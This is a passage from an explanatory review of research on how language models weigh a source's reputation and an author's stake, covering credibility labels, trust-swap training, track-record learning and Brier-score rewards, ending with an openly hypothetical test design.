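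They also tested whether authority helps, using 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each question. Choosing pages by their judged authority led to more accurate answers than choosing them by relevance. The researchers deliberately picked subjects on which obscure sites often mislead, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. It would disappear if the most prominent site belonged to the company the question was about.

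In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed pictures of news articles to vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, and changed only the name at the top of the page. They asked the models whether the news source was credible and trustworthy, and measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Zero means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score ranged from 6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*.

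The model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00, because there were only eight outlets. The model also made at least one clear mistake, scoring the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* when the professional ratings put the *Mirror* higher. Larger models tended to distinguish more strongly between outlets and to rank them more as people do.

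In another test, the articles reported the same facts either with good sourcing or with warning signs of poor journalism. The outlet's name affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did. Liao and Cao treat this as a failure to weigh the evidence on the page. But they asked about the source, and a reader who knows the *New York Times* well shouldn't change their opinion of it much after one bad article. The result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the article was true.

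Liao and Cao traced the judgement to a few of the model's middle-to-late layers, the successive steps in which it processes its input. Adjusting the activity there reduced the outlet's advantage over the content by 41%, and also worked for outlets they hadn't used to find the adjustment. This could make the model rely less on a newspaper's reputation, but would not make it notice when the newspaper had something to gain. Across the models they tested, the outlet's name, logo or web address could outweigh the content, but a named author could not, even though the author's name is sometimes the only clue that the writer has a stake in the conclusion.

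## Can fine-tuning teach a calibrated discount?

Any discount that a model learns in pretraining is a by-product of predicting text. In fine-tuning, developers choose the examples and decide what counts as a good response, so they could reward the right discount directly. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way to discount for an author's stake and then compared the discount with how often claims by authors with that stake turned out to be true. The closest experiments have trained models to use credibility labels, to judge sources by their records or to state accurate probabilities.

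Models need fine-tuning because reminding them of an author's motives in the prompt helped only a little with real advertisements. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, studied models that answer questions from a company's customer records, such as whether a sales lead is worth pursuing. The records included assertions by sales representatives, who have an incentive to be optimistic. These assertions misled seven models from four providers 87% to 97% of the time, and the models approved deals that the company's own records ruled out. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly did no better.

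### Training on labelled documents

An early approach was to label each document's credibility and train a model to use the labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, first put the labels "high", "medium" and "low" in the prompt, and found that even ChatGPT made little use of them. They then built about 15,000 training examples from existing question-answering datasets, labelling each document or sentence by how well a search tool rated its match to the question. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that used both the labels and the contents to reach the answer. The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to write such explanations.

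One of their tests used four-option news quiz questions. The model read real news articles and fake ones that other language models had written to support a wrong option. The table shows how often models answered correctly when three quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | Without labels | With labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on similar examples without labels | 32.9% | 38.3% |
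| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on labelled documents | not tested | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on labelled documents | not tested | 61.3% |

The second row is the fairest comparison for LLaMA, because any fine-tuning on questions and answers would have helped. Training with the labels added about six percentage points over that row. It added far more when the problem was outdated articles, raising accuracy from 58.9% to 82.6%.

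Pan and colleagues also tried deleting the documents with low labels. This worked less well than keeping them, because the labels were imperfect and some of the deleted documents contained useful information. English courts similarly lost useful testimony when they excluded interested witnesses.

But in the news test, the labels were much more informative than an author's stake usually is. The researchers labelled every fake article low and every article from a reputable site high, so a model could do very well by believing whatever was marked high. This training did not reward a model for working out how much to believe an interested party.

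The training labels measured relevance to the question, not reliability, yet the fine-tuned models also followed labels based on a document's age or source. They had learned to prefer documents marked high, whatever the mark stood for. Such a model would probably follow a label for the author's stake too, but somebody else would have to work out what the label should be. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on using labels and that assigning them needs more work.

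Others apply the labels without fine-tuning. *CrAM* adjusts the attention weights on each document in parts of a model, according to the document's credibility score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) instead reranks the search results, multiplying each document's search score by a fixed number for its type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.70 for an organisation's report and 0.50 for a blog. In a small test with ten health queries, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of deliberately misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%. The multipliers don't depend on the author's stake, so a drug trial in a peer-reviewed journal gets 0.95 whether a charity or the drug's manufacturer paid for it.

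*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility from how well a document agrees with the others, so nobody has to assign labels. This could fail badly on sales claims, because retailers' copies of a manufacturer's figure agree perfectly and would make a dissenting laboratory look unreliable.

### What should a label change?

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, ask which parts of a model's answer trust labels should affect. Their test, TRUSTSWAP, gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's name and a trust label. The model returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a decision about whether to search for more evidence. The researchers then swap the HIGH and LOW labels, leave the wording of the evidence unchanged,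 and ask again.

Under their rule, the labels should change the model's confidence and its decision to search, but the verdict should depend only on the content of the evidence. They give two reasons. First, labels come from outside the text, so they may be wrong, outdated, or altered by an attacker. Second, the model can already respond to a doubtful source by lowering its confidence or searching for more evidence.

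The tests covered five models and 1,584 claims from three datasets, with two versions of the prompt. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did search requests. But swapping the labels also changed verdicts. Among cases where a model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap, between 4% and 23% of verdicts changed for the Qwen3 models, depending on the dataset and prompt, and between 16% and 50% changed for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

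The next table gives results for the main setting, real-world claims with a neutral prompt. Two rows show models that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to each prompt, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The rule rewarded correct verdicts, proper formatting and citing the right evidence, and did not use the trust labels. The rows marked "swapped copies" show a remedy explained below.

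| Model | Verdicts changed by the swap | Changes between "supported" and "refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with swapped copies | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with swapped copies | 14.7% | 3.0% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% |

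Reinforcement learning made the 8-billion-parameter model change its verdict more often in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, though the reward did not refer to source labels. The training data may have encouraged the model to rely on them. Of the 311 training claims, every one with a LOW source was false, so a model could earn rewards by treating LOW as meaning "refuted". That shortcut can't fully explain the increase, because a model that had learned it should have switched more often between "supported" and "refuted". The 8-billion-parameter model did so less often after training, and almost all the extra changes were to or from "not enough information".

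### The case for letting the verdict move

Those extra changes are mistakes under some rules but not others. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that the US immigration agency ICE removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence is two figures from the agency's own website. When the site was labelled HIGH, a model answered "supported" with 0.95 confidence. When the site was labelled LOW, it answered "not enough information" with confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, and asked for more evidence. Su and colleagues count the new verdict as an error.

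But the agency has a stake in how many gang members the public thinks it removed. The label HIGH described the site's general reliability and didn't account for this stake. If the agency's word is the only evidence, a reader who distrusts it could reasonably answer "not enough information", even if the figures are correct.

The rule works well for arguments that a reader can check and badly for testimony. In the earlier filter example, the probability that the filter worked was 0.77 when an independent tester said "it works" but only 0.33 when a seller said it. A reader that calls a claim supported when its probability is above 0.5 should therefore give different verdicts on identical text. Keeping the verdict at "supported" while confidence drops to 0.33 would give the shopper two conflicting answers.

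Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, so they count changes to or from "not enough information" separately. Under a rule that allows those changes, reinforcement learning did no harm in the 8-billion-parameter model, where switches between "supported" and "refuted" fell or stayed the same in all six settings.

Those switches are much harder to justify, since even a complete discount only removes a source's support. In the 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, 74% of them occurred where there was at least one HIGH source and no LOW one, so the swap lowered every trusted source together. No sensible discount could turn that evidence from support into refutation. But even a complete change of verdict might be reasonable where the sources disagree and the swap reverses which of them is trustworthy.

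### Giving both versions the same answer

Su and colleagues used what they call trust-swap augmentation to make verdicts less sensitive to labels. Each training claim appeared twice, once with its original labels and once with HIGH and LOW swapped, with the same correct verdict both times. A model whose verdict changed with the labels would get at least one of the two wrong, so training favoured verdicts that didn't depend on the labels.

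In the 4-billion-parameter model, this cut label-driven changes by 7% to 35% in four of the six settings. Accuracy held up, and confidence and search requests still responded to the labels. The training also reduced changes when the researchers removed the labels, which they had not done during training. But it did not reduce switches between "supported" and "refuted", and it had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model in any setting. Su and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the larger model learned too little from the swapped copies because it trained for the same 25 steps at a quarter of the learning rate.

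They also tried rewarding appropriate trust directly, for example by giving points when confidence tracked the labels. The method looked promising in single trial runs but made no difference over five runs. The main result for swapped copies comes from three runs, so it deserves some caution too.

The method correctly teaches a model to ignore the author's role when a reader can check the argument. Applied to testimony, it would remove the correlation between role and truth that the model needs to learn. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of claims from sellers and from independent testers, and that 55% of the sellers' claims and 85% of the testers' claims are true. If a developer adds a copy of every document with the author's role swapped and the answer unchanged, 70% of the claims under each role will be true. The best a model can then do is answer 0.70 for both, which is too high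 for sellers and too low for testers.

In Su and colleagues' experiment, the labels still affected the models' confidence because the reward didn't score confidence. If developers combined swapped copies with a reward for accurate confidence, they would also train the models' confidence not to depend on the source.

### Judging the source before reading the answer

A model that receives no labels has to judge its sources itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this from a source's past answers. In their basic set-up, a model read five earlier questions with answers from two other models, one always right and one always wrong. It then had to answer a new question after reading the two models' answers to it.

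Rewarding correct final answers made the models more accurate, but it didn't teach them to use the record. The researchers showed this by reversing the roles in the last round, so that the model that had always been right was now wrong. A reader that relied on the record should have done much worse, but when the other models' reasoning was visible, the reversal lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It was choosing the answer that looked better, largely regardless of who had given it.

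So Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history, writes a profile of each source and names the most reliable one. In the second, it receives the profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. It earns one reward for naming the right source and another for the right final answer. The table gives Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics and programming questions.

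| Training | Mathematics, answers only | Programming, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Programming, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the answer | 73.0% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| One stage, both rewards | 62.2% | 55.4% | 75.7% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the answer | 75.7% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, both rewards | 81.1% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

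When the model could see everything at once, rewarding it for naming the reliable source made it worse. It learned to guess which source was reliable from the new answers instead of the record. Hiding the new answers until the model had judged the sources removed this shortcut, and the same reward then helped a lot.

Larger models benefited from the two stages even without training. In a harder version, one source answered correctly and three deliberately put errors into their answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100% when the sources gave only their answers. The test had 40 questions, so the gain is four answers. Reversing the sources' roles lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%, which shows that it had begun to rely on the record.

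However, a source's track record is different from its stake in the conclusion. The sources in these experiments gained nothing from being believed, and even the deceptive ones were perfectly predictable from their records because they gave wrong answers in every round. A filter company with a perfect record on sizes and delivery times could still exaggerate how much lead its filter removes, like Fred, the reliable speaker who lied to Wilma. Zhou and colleagues warn that models may rely too heavily on sources that were once reliable. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) addresses a related problem by varying the subject of a claim as well as the speaker's record, since a good record on one subject may mean little on another.

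Separating the stages might still help a model account for an author's stake, though nobody seems to have tried it. Before reading a page's claims, the model could read who wrote it, what they sell and who paid them. It would then need to list the conclusions that would benefit the author and check each claim against that list. A single trust score wouldn't work, because a reader should believe a seller more when she admits a fault.

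### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Discounting evidence is a matter of degree, unlike choosing the more reliable of two sources. To learn the right degree, a model needs a reward that is highest when its stated probability is right, such as one based on the Brier score. For a single claim, the score is (p − θ)², where p is the probability the model gives and θ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The Brier score for a set of claims is the average of these scores, so lower is better.

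Suppose a share q of the claims in a set are true, and the reader gives the same probability p to all of them. The average is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the reader's answer. The first is zero only when p equals q, so the reader does best by answering with the true rate. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. If a developer instead gave one point for landing on the right side of 0.5, a model would score the same for answering 0.99 as for answering 0.55, so training on that score would not teach it the difference.

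In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to train models to weigh biological evidence. They took 96,000 training examples from three fields: how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. Each example stated a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug increases a particular gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model read up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Exactly half the hypotheses were supported, and a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

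Without training, language models did worse than that. Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning first, scored 0.334, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277. They could often tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their probabilities were too low on average. After reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − θ)², Qwen3-30B scored 0.193. A version that reasoned before answering scored slightly worse, at 0.207.

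The researchers also checked whether models changed their minds by the right amount when they read a new result. Their measure is a slope, β:

β = change in the log-odds that the hypothesis is supported / change in the model's own log-odds

The numerator comes from the outcomes and the denominator from the model's answers before and after the new result. If β is 1, the model's updates are the right size on average. If β is below 1, the model overreacts, and if it is above 1, the model underreacts. Before training, Qwen3-30B had a β of 0.13, which means that when a result justified multiplying the odds by 1.3, the model multiplied them by about 7.5. Training raised β to 0.89, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 1.34 for the same result. The two commercial models had values between 0.13 and 0.89.

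A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a good slope. Igoe and colleagues also trained a classifier, which replaces the model's written answer with a single number. It had the best Brier score, 0.177, but a slope of only 0.41. Its forecasts were accurate overall even though it overreacted to individual results. A developer who wanted a calibrated discount would therefore have to measure the discount itself.

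The training also transferred badly to new subjects. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it scored 0.234 for the genes that cancer cells need, 0.254 for drug effects and 0.299 for human traits. The last two are worse than always answering 0.5. The classifier kept 58% to 86% of its improvement in calibration, but essentially none of its improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were supported in every field. By analogy, a model trained on sales claims might give suitably cautious probabilities for political claims but fail to distinguish the ones that deserve doubt.

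None of this evidence came from an author with a stake in the conclusion. The models read standardised summaries of experimental results, with no company trying to sell a drug and no one choosing which results to publish. Igoe and colleagues suggest that future work could use the same approach to study conflicts of interest.

Other work has applied similar scores to what models read. *CalibraRL* (2026) adds a Brier penalty when training models to answer from retrieved documents, but the penalty applies to a model's confidence in its answer, not its trust in the source. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) scored trust in a source. In a game, a model stated how likely a reporter was to be truthful, received a score under a quadratic rule like Brier's, and then learned whether the report was true. Its stated trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76 as the reporters'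 records accumulated. A simple warning that reports were not always accurate instead led a model to stop assessing the reporter at all. The scores gave the model feedback within a conversation but did not retrain it, and the game again concerned general reliability.

### An illustration: how to test for a calibrated discount

The following test is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and its percentages are invented.

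Suppose researchers collect claims by interested parties and independently establish that 55% of them are true. If a reader can't tell the true ones from the false ones, its best answer is 0.55 for each, which gives a Brier score of 0.248. A credulous reader who answers 0.80 scores 0.310. A reader who distrusts every claim and answers 0.20 scores 0.370, the worst of the three, because 0.20 is further from 0.55 than 0.80 is.

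A reader can do better than 0.248 by using more information. Suppose half the sellers face heavy fines for false advertising, and 80% of their claims are true, compared with 30% of the other sellers' claims. Overall, 55% of claims are still true, but a reader who answers 0.80 for the first group and 0.30 for the second scores 0.185.

These claims alone would make a poor test, since always answering 0.50 gets a Brier score of 0.250, almost as good as always answering the calibrated 0.55. The researchers should therefore add claims from independent authors, of which 85% are true, and statements against interest, of which 95% are true. The table gives the Brier score for each kind of claim and the average for a test with equal numbers of all three.

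| Reader's answer | Claims in the author's interest (55% true) | Independent claims (85% true) | Statements against interest (95% true) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.20 | 0.370 | 0.550 | 0.610 | 0.510 |
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.218 | 0.208 | 0.224 |
| Always 0.80 | 0.310 | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.170 |
| The true rate for each kind | 0.248 | 0.128 | 0.048 | 0.141 |

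The credulous reader ranks second on the average because most claims in the test are true, so researchers should report each column separately. The fourth column also shows whether a model has only learned to answer 0.55 whenever a seller speaks. If a seller says her own filter stops removing lead in hard water, that model scores 0.208 instead of the 0.048 it could have scored.

#### Matched documents

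To isolate the effect of the author's stake, each document should have two versions, one attributed to a seller and one to an independent tester, with the same wording and the same information about the author's expertise and record. Unlike in trust-swap augmentation, the two versions must not share an answer. Across the set, 55% of the sellers' claims and 85% of the testers' claims should be true.

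A simulation could produce any number of such documents. In the earlier example of selective publication, a filter that tested positive had an 87% chance of working if the laboratory had run a single test, but only a 65% chance if a company had run five and published a positive one. A program could generate thousands of filters, run the tests, and describe one positive result for each in identical words. The researchers would then know whether each claim was true and exactly how much to discount a company's reports.

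A model trained this way would learn the simulation's rates, which may not match those of real companies. The final test should therefore use real claims that later evidence has settled. Sales representatives' forecasts are one possibility, since a company's records eventually show which deals succeeded.

The discount itself would be the most informative result. In the matched pairs, a calibrated model's answers should average 0.30 lower for sellers than for testers. A model that ignored the stake and answered 0.70 to both would score 0.210, compared with 0.188 for a calibrated model. That difference is small even though the model has failed completely to discount, and researchers would need about 260 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

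An adapted version of Igoe and colleagues' slope can show whether a model overreacts or underreacts to the stake. It would divide the true difference in log-odds between testers' and sellers' claims by the same difference in the model's answers. A model that answered 0.85 for testers and 0.20 for sellers would have a slope of 0.49, because it overreacted to the stake. One that answered 0.85 and 0.80 would have a slope of 4.4, because it barely reacted.

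#### Stakes the model has not seen

The researchers could train a model on documents by authors who earn sales commissions or sponsorship, then test it on authors who stand to lose a reputation, a lawsuit or an election. The share of these authors' claims that are true should differ between groups. If it were 55% in every group, a model could succeed by memorizing that number, just as Igoe and colleagues' classifier may have benefited from the even split in all three fields. The documents would also have to include facts that let a reader estimate the new rate, such as the penalty for lying and the chance of getting caught.

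Some items should contain arguments that the model can check completely, such as a calculation of a cartridge's cost per litre. If the model lowers its probability for these because of the author's stake, it is discounting too widely.

#### Shortcuts

A model might learn to recognise advertising language and ignore who wrote it. It would then discount too little when a seller writes like a scientist and too much when a laboratory's press release reads like an advertisement, so the test should include both cases.

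The model might also guess from the subject matter. Before seeing any evidence, Igoe and colleagues' classifier gave the right answer an average probability of 0.73 in the field of human traits, because neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, which revealed some of the answers. Researchers could detect this by running the test once with the author's identity removed and once with the claim removed. If the model still did well, it would not be learning what the stake means for the claim.

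A model might also learn to trust whichever claim most documents agree on, so in some items several companies that share an interest should make the same false claim, while a single independent source contradicts them.

It is easy to teach a model blanket distrust by accident. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist wrong arguments lost the ability to accept right ones, while models trained on both kinds were the most accurate overall. The same problem affects instructions. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, told seven models to change an answer only when they could verify the reason. This mostly changed how readily the models gave in to a user, and made only one of them better at telling a correction from a manipulation. They measured these two effects separately by challenging each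 model both when it was right and when it was wrong. A test of whether models discount claims by the author's stake would likewise need enough true claims by sellers to show whether a model can still accept them.

Finally, a model trained on statements against interest might learn to trust any author who admits a fault, so the test should include sellers who admit a fault that would barely hurt their sales and then make a false claim about lead.
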